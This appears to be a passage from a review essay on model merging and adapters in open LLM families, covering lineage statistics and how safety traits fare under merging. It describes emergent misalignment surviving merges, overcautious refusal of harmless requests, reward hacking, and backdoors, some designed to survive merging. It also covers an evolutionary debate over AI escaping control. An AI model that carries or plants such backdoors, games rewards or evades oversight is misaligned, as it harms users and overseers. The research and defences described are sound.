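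Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, counted the links between parents and children in the data set of Laufer and colleagues. Of the links from text-generating parents, 22,928 were fine-tunes, 11,594 were merges, 10,487 were quantizations and only 97 were adapters. Counting links inflates the share of merges, because each merge has at least two parents. If every merge had exactly two text-generating parents, there would be 5,797 merged models, making merges about 15% of the children instead of 26% of the links. The near absence of adapters also shows that this selection is unrepresentative, perhaps because few adapters are labelled with their task.

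Downloads give a better idea of how many people a merged model reaches. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Merged models' share of these downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025.

| What the researchers counted | Merges |
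|---|---|
| Downloads of the most popular models in 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | 1.3% |
| Derived models on Hugging Face (Wei and colleagues) | 2.2% |
| Links from text-generating parents (Cebrian) | 26% |
| Models on the Open LLM Leaderboard (Tamura and colleagues) | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B descendants on the leaderboard (Tamura and colleagues) | 57% |

Merging is thus a minor activity on the platform overall but common among hobbyists and researchers who compete with language models of a few popular sizes. A trait that starts in such a group could pass through many merges without reaching most users.

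The wider Qwen series has grown quickly since then. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 derivatives, with about 180 to 210 added a day over the first seven months of the year. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. These totals differ too much to describe the same set of models, and none of them shows how many are merges. If merges had the same 2.2% share here as on the whole platform, developers would be adding about four Qwen merges a day.

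### Published adapters and adapters in use

Each adapter in these counts has one recorded parent, the base model it was trained for. Publishing an adapter is by itself closer to fine-tuning than to recombination. An adapter is comparable to a plasmid when someone else attaches it to their own copy of the base, combines it with another adapter or merges it into a fine-tuned model. If that person doesn't publish the result, no family tree includes it.

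Downloads are again the closest available measure. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models made by parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods such as LoRA accounted for 6.1% of downloads in 2023 and 8.8% in 2025, nearly seven times the share of merges. But a download doesn't show whether the user combined the adapter with anything other than its original base model.

Many adapters also have little to do with language models. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table of derived models by organisation, lists 38,823 derivatives of models from Black Forest Labs, the company behind the image generator FLUX, and 37,779 of them are adapters. Adapters account for 94,320 of the 134,553 derivatives of Qwen models and 13,225 of the 38,818 derivatives of Meta's. Longpre and colleagues describe online communities that used adapters to build libraries of artistic styles for image generators. Sharing adapters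 is therefore well established for picture styles, but the totals overstate how many adapters could pass a skill or disposition between language models.

### Few derived models become parents

Recombination can build up traits over generations only if merged models become parents themselves. Most derived models never do. In the network of Wei and colleagues, only 29,286 models had both a recorded parent and a recorded child, about one in 21 of the models with a parent.

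Wei and colleagues also measured whether developers who could build on such a model did so or went back to its parent. For the 90 days after a model's release, they counted the new models derived only from it (X), only from its parents (Z) and from both (Y):

index = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

If three new models build only on the child, two only on the parent and one on both, the index is 1/6, or about 0.17. It is −1 if all new models build only on the parent and 1 if they all build only on the child. The average was −0.53, so developers mostly kept building on the older model. Fine-tunes had the highest values and adapters the lowest overall. Merges were concentrated near −1, but a small minority attracted many descendants of their own.

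A low value means that long chains of merges, like the 14 successive Mistral merges described earlier, are rare. Developers usually build new variants from a well-known model, so the variants don't inherit what other people's merges have accumulated. A low value doesn't show that a model is poor, because a famous parent attracts many developers however good its children are.

### Links between families

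None of these counts separates merges within a family from merges between families. The network of Wei and colleagues gives only indirect evidence of merges between families. Its largest connected part contains 43.7% of all the models, including Qwen1.5-7B and two early language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. These three were pretrained separately, so they would be the roots of unconnected trees if every model had a single parent. Some models with several recorded parents must therefore connect them. Laufer and colleagues had predicted that nearly all models might belong to a single connected network if merging became popular.

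The whole network has 61,386 roots, meaning models without a recorded parent, but only 29,362 separate parts, so connections between different roots are common. Many of these roots may not be base models, however, because a fine-tune whose maker named no parent looks the same in the data.

A recorded merge may not be a mixture of weights, either. For example, Wei and colleagues show Google's image-reading model SigLIP 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among the parents of NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, a model that accepts images. The two parents have different designs and do different jobs, so nobody could average them weight by weight. Developers of such models usually connect an image reader to a language model and train them to work together. This is exchange between organisations and between model families, but each parent is added as a whole component.

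In Cebrian's data, recorded merges seldom add image handling to a line of text models. Of the 11,594 merge links from text-generating parents, 12 (about one in a thousand) led to a model that handles both images and text. Fine-tuning did so about twice as often, in 50 of 22,928 links. About 60% of the models that handle both had no recorded parent, and among the fine-tuned ones, 94.5% of the links came from parents that already handled both.

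The ability to read images therefore spread mainly through descent from a few new founders. In the main families, the first model that handled images appeared between about one and 26 months after the first text model. But reading images requires extra parts and training data, so a trait that needs neither could spread more easily through merging.

### Merging inside companies

Companies also average weights while making a model, and public family trees omit almost all of this. The simplest form averages copies of a model saved at different points in a single training run. Song and Zheng trace it to a 2018 method called stochastic weight averaging. These parents all belong to one lineage, so averaging them adds no outside skills, and the purpose is to make the model more reliable.

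Several developers have described going further. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it averaged models from experiments with different data or settings at each training stage after pretraining. Google's 2024 report on Gemma 2 describes averaging models from runs with different settings. These merges resemble the model soups described earlier, whose parents had trained for much the same purpose.

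The Canadian company Cohere came closer to recombination with Command A in 2025. It trained specialist models for areas such as programming and mathematics from a common starting model, merged them, and trained the result further. In all three cases, the parents were the company's own models.

Such merging can combine the work of different teams within a company. The company can prepare for it by giving every specialist model the same base and answer formats, whereas people merging strangers' models on Hugging Face have to use them as published. But a company's internal merges don't add traits from other developers unless one of the parents was trained on outside data or another company's outputs. Once the company publishes the merged model, every descendant can inherit its traits through ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3's many descendants inherit the result of Meta's averaging, even though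 their family trees begin with a single published model.

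## What happens to safety-relevant traits under merging?

People usually merge models to combine their skills, but the child can inherit anything the parents' weights contain. One parent may refuse harmful requests, another may give dangerous advice, and a third may carry a behaviour someone secretly planted. Any of these traits can survive the merge or fade, and sometimes the child shows a trait that none of its parents showed.

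*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) tested several popular merging methods on language models and found that they passed on misalignment, meaning unsafe or unwanted behaviour, along with expertise. Later experiments suggest that the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is too strong as a general rule, because the result depends heavily on the other parent models and on which behaviour researchers test.

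### Misalignment from one parent or from both

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful data can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may also give a harmful answer when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Such a model has a narrow trait, which it learned directly from the training data, and a broad trait, which nobody trained for.

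Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, compared how well the two traits survive a merge. They used four published adapters: for both Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, one that had learned bad medical advice and one that had learned risky financial advice. They mixed each with a benign adapter at seven ratios, after scaling the benign adapter's changes to the same size. Another language model judged the answers. Retention is the rate of misaligned answers after the merge divided by the rate before it.

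They also merged the medical adapter with the financial one. These parents have different narrow traits but share the broad trait. Retention here compares the child's rate with the weighted average of its parents' rates. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained.

| Partner's share of the merge | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
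|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 60% | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

Broad misalignment survived merging almost completely when both parents had it, but disappeared in an equal merge when only one did. An equal merge keeps half of each parent's weight changes, so halving the changes that caused the misalignment was enough to remove it.

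Merging weakened the narrow trait less than the broad one. When the benign adapter had a 40% share, the Qwen medical adapter kept 37% of its bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Across the four adapters and seven ratios, the narrow trait was retained significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad trait was never retained significantly better. Results were similar when the Llama adapters were merged with two other benign adapters, one for mathematics and one for retrieving information.

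This could mislead a developer who merges a suspicious adapter with benign ones and then tests the child only with general questions. The child may no longer show the broad misalignment those questions would have detected, but still give dangerous medical advice. The gap between how much of the broad and narrow traits survives varies. When the researchers mixed in random changes with a 25% share, the Qwen medical adapter kept 38% of its broad trait and 67% of its narrow one, while the Qwen financial adapter kept 87% and 88%.

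To find out why the broad trait is more fragile, Zhou and Rodolà deleted parts of an adapter's changes without merging it. Keeping only the largest quarter of the changes preserved 74% of the broad trait and 86% of the narrow one on Qwen. Keeping a random quarter preserved neither, while keeping a random three quarters preserved 48% of the broad trait and 67% of the narrow one. Both traits therefore depend mainly on the large changes, but the narrow one appears to be stored more redundantly, so it can survive losing more of them.

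The merging rule also affects how much of a trait survives. On Qwen, with a 10% benign share, plain mixing left 85% of the broad trait and TIES left 48%, although TIES can in principle keep a change from a single parent in full. TIES also weakened the narrow trait more, leaving 66% compared with 85% after plain mixing.

Each misalignment rate comes from many answers to only eight questions, so the results may depend on those questions more than the large number of answers suggests. The researchers wrote the financial questions themselves because the published adapters came with none. A human checked 62 answers and agreed with the judging model on 90% of them.

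Scaling the benign adapter's changes also makes the experiment less like an ordinary merge. Without scaling, the mathematics adapter produced the same pattern, but the retrieval adapter removed both the broad and the narrow misalignment at a share of only 10%. So one strongly aligned parent can correct a bad one, the reverse of what Hammoud and colleagues' subtitle suggests.

### When refusal crowds out recognition

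One desirable trait can also dominate a merge at the expense of another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the small model Gemma-3-1B, one to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's safety training. They then merged the two copies in equal shares.

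| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Parent trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Parent trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept almost all of the refusing parent's tendency to refuse but lost nearly all ability to grade harm. They also inherited much of that parent's overcaution, refusing about a fifth to a quarter of harmless requests. A developer who tested them only on jailbreaks would have missed both problems.

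The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so the parents had not simply learned opposite changes. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the relative size of the changes decided the outcome. The refusing parent had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with about 9,000 for the grading parent, and its changes were four to five times as large in every layer. Where the parents changed a weight in opposite directions, the refusing parent's change was larger 73.5% of the time, which gives it an advantage under TIES.

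The size of the changes doesn't fully explain the results. When the refusing parent was retrained on only 9,000 examples, its large changes became much rarer, but a plain average still graded just 10.5% of requests correctly and refused 58.8% of jailbreaks. DARE with TIES graded 20.0% of requests correctly but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks.

Random guessing among four levels would score about 25%, so even the best of these merged models did worse than guessing. Many of their answers may therefore have contained no valid level, perhaps because the models refused to give one. The scores don't show whether a model has lost the ability to judge harm or no longer reports its judgement.

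### Traits that seem to appear from nowhere

A developer who tests both parents would still want to know whether the child can have traits that neither parent showed. Zhou and Rodolà looked for such traits in activation oracles, which are adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal signals. Researchers use them to check what a model is hiding.

One parent oracle was trained to classify signals, and the other to answer questions about the hidden instructions a model had received. A third oracle, trained on both tasks together, could also uncover secret words that other models had learned to conceal, without being trained to do so. It succeeded in 23.7% of cases where the word was not already obvious. Neither parent exceeded 9.5%, and merges of the parents ranged from 6.2% to 12.6%. The best merge kept 84% of the jointly trained oracle's performance at classification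 but only 53% of its performance at finding secret words.

The geometric limit on repeated merging applies here too. A weighted merge can only combine its parents' task vectors, and the best combination captured only 37% of the squared length of the joint oracle's change on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. When the researchers gradually added the rest of the change on Qwen, success at finding secret words rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%. The added part scored 0% on its own.

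Training on both tasks produced an ability that merging two specialist models did not. This is some evidence that merging rarely creates complex new abilities, including harmful ones, but it concerns only one ability. The result also means developers may not be able to build a good auditing tool by merging simpler ones.

A trait can also seem new in a merged model when it comes from an earlier ancestor. In *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, Zou (2026) merged two adapters for Qwen3-14B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. One adapter was trained on medical text and the other on medical instructions. Zou reports that as the medical-text adapter's share grew, the merged model began to write out its reasoning again, even though the instruction adapter and the prompt were meant to suppress this.

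One simple explanation is dilution. If only the instruction adapter suppresses the written reasoning, reducing its share of the merge weakens the suppression, and the base model's earlier behavior returns. Biologists call a trait that reappears after skipping generations an atavism.

However, the evidence for this return is thin. Zou's main figure, a 3- to 15-fold increase in written reasoning, compares the medical-text adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of mixing them. Zou also acknowledges that the medical training data may have contained written reasoning, which the adapters could have learned to imitate.

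A change in the prompt's wording can also bring back a suppressed behaviour, without any merging. When told not to show its reasoning, an unmodified Qwen3-8B still showed signs of reasoning in 1% to 2% of its answers. With a stricter prompt that named the forbidden marker and defined any visible reasoning as a failure, the rate was 64% to 72%.

### Mixing an aligned model with its base

Merges between a base model and its own instruction-tuned version give clearer evidence that dilution can undo safety training. Instruction tuning makes models more helpful and safer but also overconfident. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) made such merges to reverse the overconfidence.

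On a difficult knowledge test, Gemma-3-12B scored 42.4% before instruction tuning and 39.8% after it. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident it was and how often it was right, rose from 0.02 to 0.53. An equal mix of the two versions scored 44.1%, higher than either parent, and had a calibration error of 0.27. Developers therefore have a good reason to make such merges even if they don't want to weaken safety.

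Because one parent is the other's base, mixing the two shrinks the changes from instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues tested how this affected toxicity and hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Safer models score higher on toxicity and lower on hazardous knowledge. The table also includes Gemma's score on an instruction-following test.

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma, toxicity safety | Gemma, hazardous knowledge | Gemma, instructions followed | Qwen2.5-7B, toxicity safety | Qwen2.5-7B, hazardous knowledge |
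|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Merging in a 10% share of the base model removed 28 of the 43 points by which instruction tuning had improved Gemma's toxicity score, but lowered its instruction-following score by less than 1 point. On Qwen, the same share removed the whole improvement in toxicity. The Gemma result resembles the earlier one for misalignment, in which two traits from the same parent faded at different speeds.

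Scores for hazardous knowledge changed by only a few points. This is expected because both versions acquired most of their knowledge in the same pretraining run, and averaging preserves what they share.

The toxicity test may have been too coarse to distinguish the less safe models. The Gemma base and the three merges closest to it all scored 43.2, which suggests they had reached the bottom of the range. The steep fall between 100% and 90% is large enough to be convincing, but the identical scores near the base don't prove that those models behave alike.

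### Is the base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that these merges add no new danger. Anyone can already download the base model, so they call it the "safety floor" and conclude that a merge of the base and its instruction-tuned version is at least as safe as the base alone. They still advise developers to test any merged model thoroughly before using it.

The reported measurements don't quite support the conclusion. All nine Qwen merges scored between 1.0 and 2.5 points below the base on toxicity safety, and all nine Gemma merges scored higher on hazardous knowledge than either parent. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but nothing guarantees that a merge will be as safe as its less safe parent, because a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. The same merges also beat both parents on some ordinary tests.

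The argument also depends on what counts as danger. Base models are poor at following instructions, which makes them less useful to someone with bad intentions. The Gemma merge with a 90% share followed instructions almost as well as the instruction-tuned model but was much closer to the base on toxicity. If it also became less willing to refuse harmful requests, it could be more dangerous than the base, because it would be both compliant and capable. The toxicity and knowledge tests don't measure whether a model refuses such requests.

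The safety floor no longer holds when a merge includes a third parent, because the argument for it covers only a base model and its own instruction-tuned version. People who merge models often combine fine-tunes from several developers. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, the underlying models gave no misaligned answers on either set of questions, but merging two misaligned adapters produced a child that kept at least 83% of its parents' broad misalignment. The child was clearly less safe than the underlying model. The common ancestor's safety is therefore a poor guide to the merge's safety if the other parents have since learned something harmful.

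Even without a third parent, the right comparison for many users is the instruction-tuned model they already have, not the base. If they replace it with a better-calibrated merge, they end up with a less safe model than before, regardless of what else the public can download.

### Using merges to spread good traits

Developers can also use merging to pass on good traits. Hammoud and colleagues propose treating safety as another skill. They generate artificial examples of safe behaviour and of the parents' specialities, then use both to choose the merge settings. They report that the resulting models did well on both safety and the specialist tasks. In the terms of evolutionary merging, safety becomes part of the fitness score used for selection.

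In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging with ordinary training as a way to make one model helpful, honest and harmless. They trained a separate version of Llama-3-8B and of Mistral-7B on each of five groups of preference data (records of which of two answers people or other models prefer), then merged the five versions of each model. For comparison, they trained single models on mixtures of all the data.

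On Llama-3, the best data mixture improved the three qualities by an average of 10.2% over the original model, and the paper's own merging method improved them by 15.0%. On Mistral, the gains were 1.5% and 3.4%. Some simpler merging methods did worse than the best data mixture, so the advantage of merging over mixing data depends on the method.

The average also hides how safety changed. The harmlessness score combines Salad-Bench, which tests whether answers are safe, with OR-Bench, which tests whether a model needlessly refuses harmless requests, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

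| Model | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3, best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3, best merge | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| Mistral, original | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Mistral, best data mixture | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Mistral, best merge | 84.3 | 80.3 |

On Llama-3, harmlessness improved only because the merged model made fewer needless refusals, and its answers became slightly less safe. On Mistral, the merge improved both. The Mistral parent trained only on harmlessness data scored 85.4 on Salad-Bench, so the merged model kept most of that parent's gain in safety despite having four other parents. Llama-3 was already safe by this measure, so it had less room to improve. Yang and colleagues show that a merge can spread safe behaviour, but mainly to a model that lacked it.

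Merging can also repair a model whose safety training has been weakened by fine-tuning, which often happens even when the new data are harmless. Song and Zheng describe earlier methods that reverse some of the damage by merging, and SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers to preserve a fine-tuned model's safety. The unmerged layers can keep the new skill at full strength. Song and Zheng also warn that merged models may be more vulnerable to jailbreaks than models trained directly for safety, so a good score on ordinary safety questions isn't enough to show that the repair worked.

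Developers can also use merging earlier, during training. To make a language model more helpful or safer, they train it with a reward model, a separate model that scores its answers. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's quirks, which is known as reward hacking. According to Song and Zheng, averaging several independently trained reward models makes reward hacking harder. As in model soups, averaging probably weakens mistakes that only one parent makes. Nobody yet knows how many reward models are best or exactly when the method works.

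### Planted behaviours

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model seems normal, so a developer who merges a stranger's model may not know it has a backdoor. If backdoors behave like other traits found in only one parent, averaging should often weaken them. Song and Zheng cite a 2024 study in which Arora and colleagues proposed merging as a defence for this reason, and because it requires no knowledge of the trigger.

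Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, tested how far this protection goes in image generators. They merged pairs of models in equal shares, with a backdoor in one parent or in both, and checked whether the trigger still produced the planted image. The trigger never worked in 10 of 14 cases, worked 0.2% of the time in one, and worked between 48% and 100% of the time in the other three. The backdoors in those three cases came from a method designed to survive merging.

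Averaging model weights therefore removes many backdoors but offers little protection against an attacker who expects the model to be merged. Song and Zheng also report that malicious developers can craft parent models that look safe alone but produce an unsafe model when merged, so testing each parent does not replace testing the merged model.

The defence that Zhang and colleagues propose doesn't need to know which parent has the backdoor or what the trigger is. It proceeds in four steps:

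1. Divide each parent's weight changes into blocks and temporarily remove one block at a time.
2. Feed the models normal images and artificially disturbed ones. A block is suspicious if it reacts much more strongly to the disturbed images, does so consistently at different mixing ratios, and isn't needed for normal images.
3. Shrink the suspicious blocks' contributions and let the trusted base model's weights take their place.
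4. Choose the strongest correction that raises the error on normal images by no more than 2%.

An earlier defence, DAM, works on a similar principle. It learns a mask that marks suspicious changes and resets them to the base model's values. But it relies on a classifier's predictions, which an image generator doesn't provide.

After the correction, no trigger produced its planted image in any of the 14 cases, over three runs each. Given the number of images tested, the triggers' true success rate could still be as high as 0.1% for small pictures and 0.5% for faces. The correction also reduced image quality in some cases. For one merged face generator, the standard measure of image error was about twice the average over all the face generators. The researchers had tuned the method on two cases with backdoors designed to survive merging, so there is little independent evidence that it works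 on this most difficult kind of backdoor. The experiments used small image generators, and the results may not carry over to language models.

### Do merges clear harmful traits the way sex clears mutations?

A classic advantage of sex is that it lets a population get rid of harmful mutations. Suppose one parent has a harmful mutation in one gene and the other parent has one in a different gene. If each gene is inherited independently, a quarter of the offspring will have neither mutation and a quarter will have both. Selection favours the first group and removes the second, eliminating two harmful mutations at once. An asexual lineage can't do this, so it accumulates harmful mutations, a process called Muller's ratchet.

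By contrast, if two parents with different backdoors are merged by equal averaging, every child inherits the weight changes behind both backdoors at half their original size. A backdoor disappears only if the halved changes are too small to make it work, in which case it disappears from every child without selection. Making more children with the same recipe won't remove a backdoor that survives.

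Selection is also less effective at removing backdoors than most harmful mutations. A mutation that weakens an organism lowers its chances of reproducing, but a backdoor doesn't affect test scores unless the test contains the trigger, so an evolutionary search won't otherwise reject a child model for carrying one. The closest biological parallel is a gene that does harm only in a rare environment, which selection can't remove until that environment occurs.

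Dilution also weakens useful changes along with harmful ones. The same averaging that removed most of the planted images removed most of Gemma's protection against toxicity when the other parent lacked it. In sexual reproduction, by contrast, some offspring can inherit the useful gene in full without the harmful one.

Unlike an organism's ancestor, a model's trusted ancestor remains available as a file, and defences such as *DiffSafeMerge* use it to replace suspicious changes with the original weights. A model family can therefore avoid Muller's ratchet if developers keep a clean copy of the base and can tell which changes to undo.

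## How well does the biological comparison hold, and what does it imply for oversight?

Merging differs from sexual reproduction in several ways, one of which is that a model's ancestors survive as files. These differences limit how much biology can predict about merged models. They also matter in a dispute over whether AI systems could evolve out of human control, and in proposals for tracking what goes into a model.

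### Where merging departs from sex

Gilestro likens a stored ancestor to a seed bank, which lets a plant population breed with its own past. Storage can help useful traits spread faster because one good parent can contribute to thousands of merges at once. Developers can also bring back a trait that newer models have lost. But a better child model doesn't displace its parent, and most developers on Hugging Face keep building on the older model, which slows the spread of new traits. Harmful versions last too, since removing a file from a repository doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

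A merge can also have any number of parents. In Gilestro's mathematical model of inheritance, the chance that at least one of N parents has a rare item of knowledge is

chance = ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

where q is the chance that any one parent has it and ρ measures how strongly the parents' knowledge is correlated. If q is 0.2 and the parents are unrelated, the chance rises from 36% with two parents to 67% with five. If ρ is 0.5, five parents give only 44%, because relatives tend to know the same things. Having the item somewhere among the parents isn't enough, however, because plain averaging dilutes it. In Gilestro's simulations every additional parent helped when the child took each item from the parent that held it most strongly, but somebody has to find out which parent that is. Extra parents therefore speed up the spread of a rare trait under routing or careful selection, and do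 little for it under plain averaging.

The third difference is that mixing is continuous. In an equal merge, every child inherits a trait that still works at half strength, so such traits spread faster than in organisms, but no child inherits a trait that needs its full strength. Behaviour can be all-or-nothing even when the weights are blended. For example, a model can follow only one convention for answering a given kind of question, such as "yes/no" or "1/2", so Gilestro treats the two conventions as alternative versions of one gene. A skill that doesn't conflict with the lineage's existing behaviour is more like a gene at a new position, and a lineage can keep adding such skills.

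Inheriting acquired skills always makes traits spread faster. Gilestro cites an experiment in which about 250 documents planted a rare behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest. Every descendant of these models starts with that behaviour, even if its lineage never merges.

People also choose which models and adapters to combine, so the traits they measure spread faster than they would under random mating. Traits that nobody measures can still spread if they come in the same weights as something people want. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, and it can spread a harmful gene widely through a population when the gene sits next to a useful one.

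In nature, no lineage helps decide what counts as success, but whoever runs a population of models sets the criterion. Gilestro calls this criterion the open problem of the whole framework. One simulation scored agents only on how much they agreed with each other, and the population settled on a wrong consensus. Gilestro concedes that this outcome was built into the scoring rule, but a developer who ranks merged models by other models' opinions is using a similar rule.

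Finally, developers can test merged models before releasing them. A cattle breeder has to raise a calf to learn how it turned out, while an evolutionary search can make a thousand models, test them and keep one. In Gilestro's simulations, screening many candidates restored the benefits of recombination in every setting where they had been lost without screening. Screening can speed the spread of useful traits and stop harmful ones, but only traits that the tests cover.

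### An adapter is not quite a plasmid

A plasmid can spread even if it harms the cells that carry it, because it copies itself and can pass to other cells. Suppose a plasmid slows its host's growth by 2% per generation, but every 100 carriers pass it to five new cells in that time. The number of carriers then grows by a factor of about 0.98 × 1.05, or 1.03, per generation relative to the cells without it.

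An adapter is a file and cannot spread on its own. A person, or a program acting for one, has to download each new copy and attach it to a model. An adapter that makes models slightly worse and offers nothing in return will attract few users, so a harmful one will spread widely only if it is useful in some other way or people are misled into installing it. Users can also detach it in one step.

Adapters can spread faster than plasmids. Cells usually have to touch to exchange a plasmid, while one uploaded adapter can reach any number of users on the same day. But adapters have a narrower range of hosts, since each works as published only within its own model family.

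The comparison holds for what the recipient gets, a ready-made ability from outside its own line of descent, but not for how the adapter multiplies. A gene that plant engineers insert into a crop is a closer counterpart. That would change if AI agents began to choose, attach and republish adapters on their own.

### Is selection by developers Darwinian?

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more descendants than others, and the differences that affect how many they leave are heritable. Public model families meet all three, at least loosely. Downloads satisfy the second condition only indirectly, because a downloaded copy leads to a descendant only if the user modifies the model and publishes the result.

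In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued from these conditions that competing companies and governments will adopt the most effective AI agents, and that those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that the conditions can hold but deny that the conclusion follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, since dogs vary, pass on their temperament and reproduce at different rates, yet breeders have produced obedient animals by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Selfishness is the expected result only if selection is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent decides what succeeds.

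Boudry and Friederich therefore treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree. They borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places populations on several scales, such as how accurately individuals are copied and how much their success depends on their own characteristics. Published models score low on the second scale, because many developers build on a model for its fame, which has little to do with what its weights would pass on.

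Another of Boudry and Friederich's scales concerns recombination. In the most typical cases of Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit from only a few parents in the previous generation. When developers share improvements freely across lineages, they argue, lines of descent mix and natural selection weakens. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same practice, which they compare to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from one another.

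Judging by bacteria, sharing seems to change what selection acts on more than it weakens selection. A resistance gene that moves between lineages gives no single lineage a lasting advantage, but the gene itself can become common in all of them. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that gene transfer is especially common in bacteria, and bacteria clearly still evolve. For models, the equivalent would be an adapter or a set of weight changes that appears in many lineages while no single lineage takes over.

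Boudry and Friederich's stronger argument is about who controls reproduction, which is also the usual test of whether an animal is domesticated. House cats pass it only partly, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems pass it so far, since people decide which models to develop, release and discard. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. They add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, because an army could select for lethal systems just as some people breed fighting dogs.

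Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competition could undermine this control. Aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets, helped by regulation and customers who cared about safety. But they concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well. Plant breeders worked in similar ignorance for centuries, and some of their potato varieties turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Merging a safety-trained model with its base carries a comparable risk, because it can bring back behaviour that the training had suppressed. This can happen without blind selection, so an argument that AI is domesticated offers little reassurance about this risk.

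### The exchange over evolvable AI

In their April 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI systems are acquiring copying, variation and selection together. Adapters and merges speed this up because a lineage can take useful changes from others instead of waiting for them to arise by chance. They see the main danger in "ecosystem" settings, where the variants that persist, spread or evade restrictions succeed whether or not anyone wants them, rather than in "breeder" settings, where people decide which variants reproduce.

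Their evidence for what happens in an ecosystem comes largely from simulations. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. As The Brighter Side of News recounts, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Nobody had programmed any of these strategies. Tierra is good evidence that cheating arises easily among self-copying programs, but its programs could reproduce without help, which merged models and adapters cannot do.

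They argue that breeding isn't necessarily safe either. Farmers select cattle for milk, which doesn't help a cow escape, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control cattle. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs far surpass the best human players and have become no harder to control. The example is weak because a chess program only chooses moves, while the systems in dispute can write code and use other software.

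The part of the exchange most relevant to merging concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Boudry quotes the April paper's objection that the domestication argument presumes central control. When models are easy to copy and hobbyists, users and competitors all do their own selecting, the result, in the paper's words, "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original company selects for docility, people who later adapt its model may select for engagement or for evading filters.

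Boudry replies that breeding by many people with different goals is still selective breeding. Medieval farmers developed crops without a central programme, and dog owners with different tastes produced very different dogs. Varied goals should make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, another version of the essay, states the underlying principle that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

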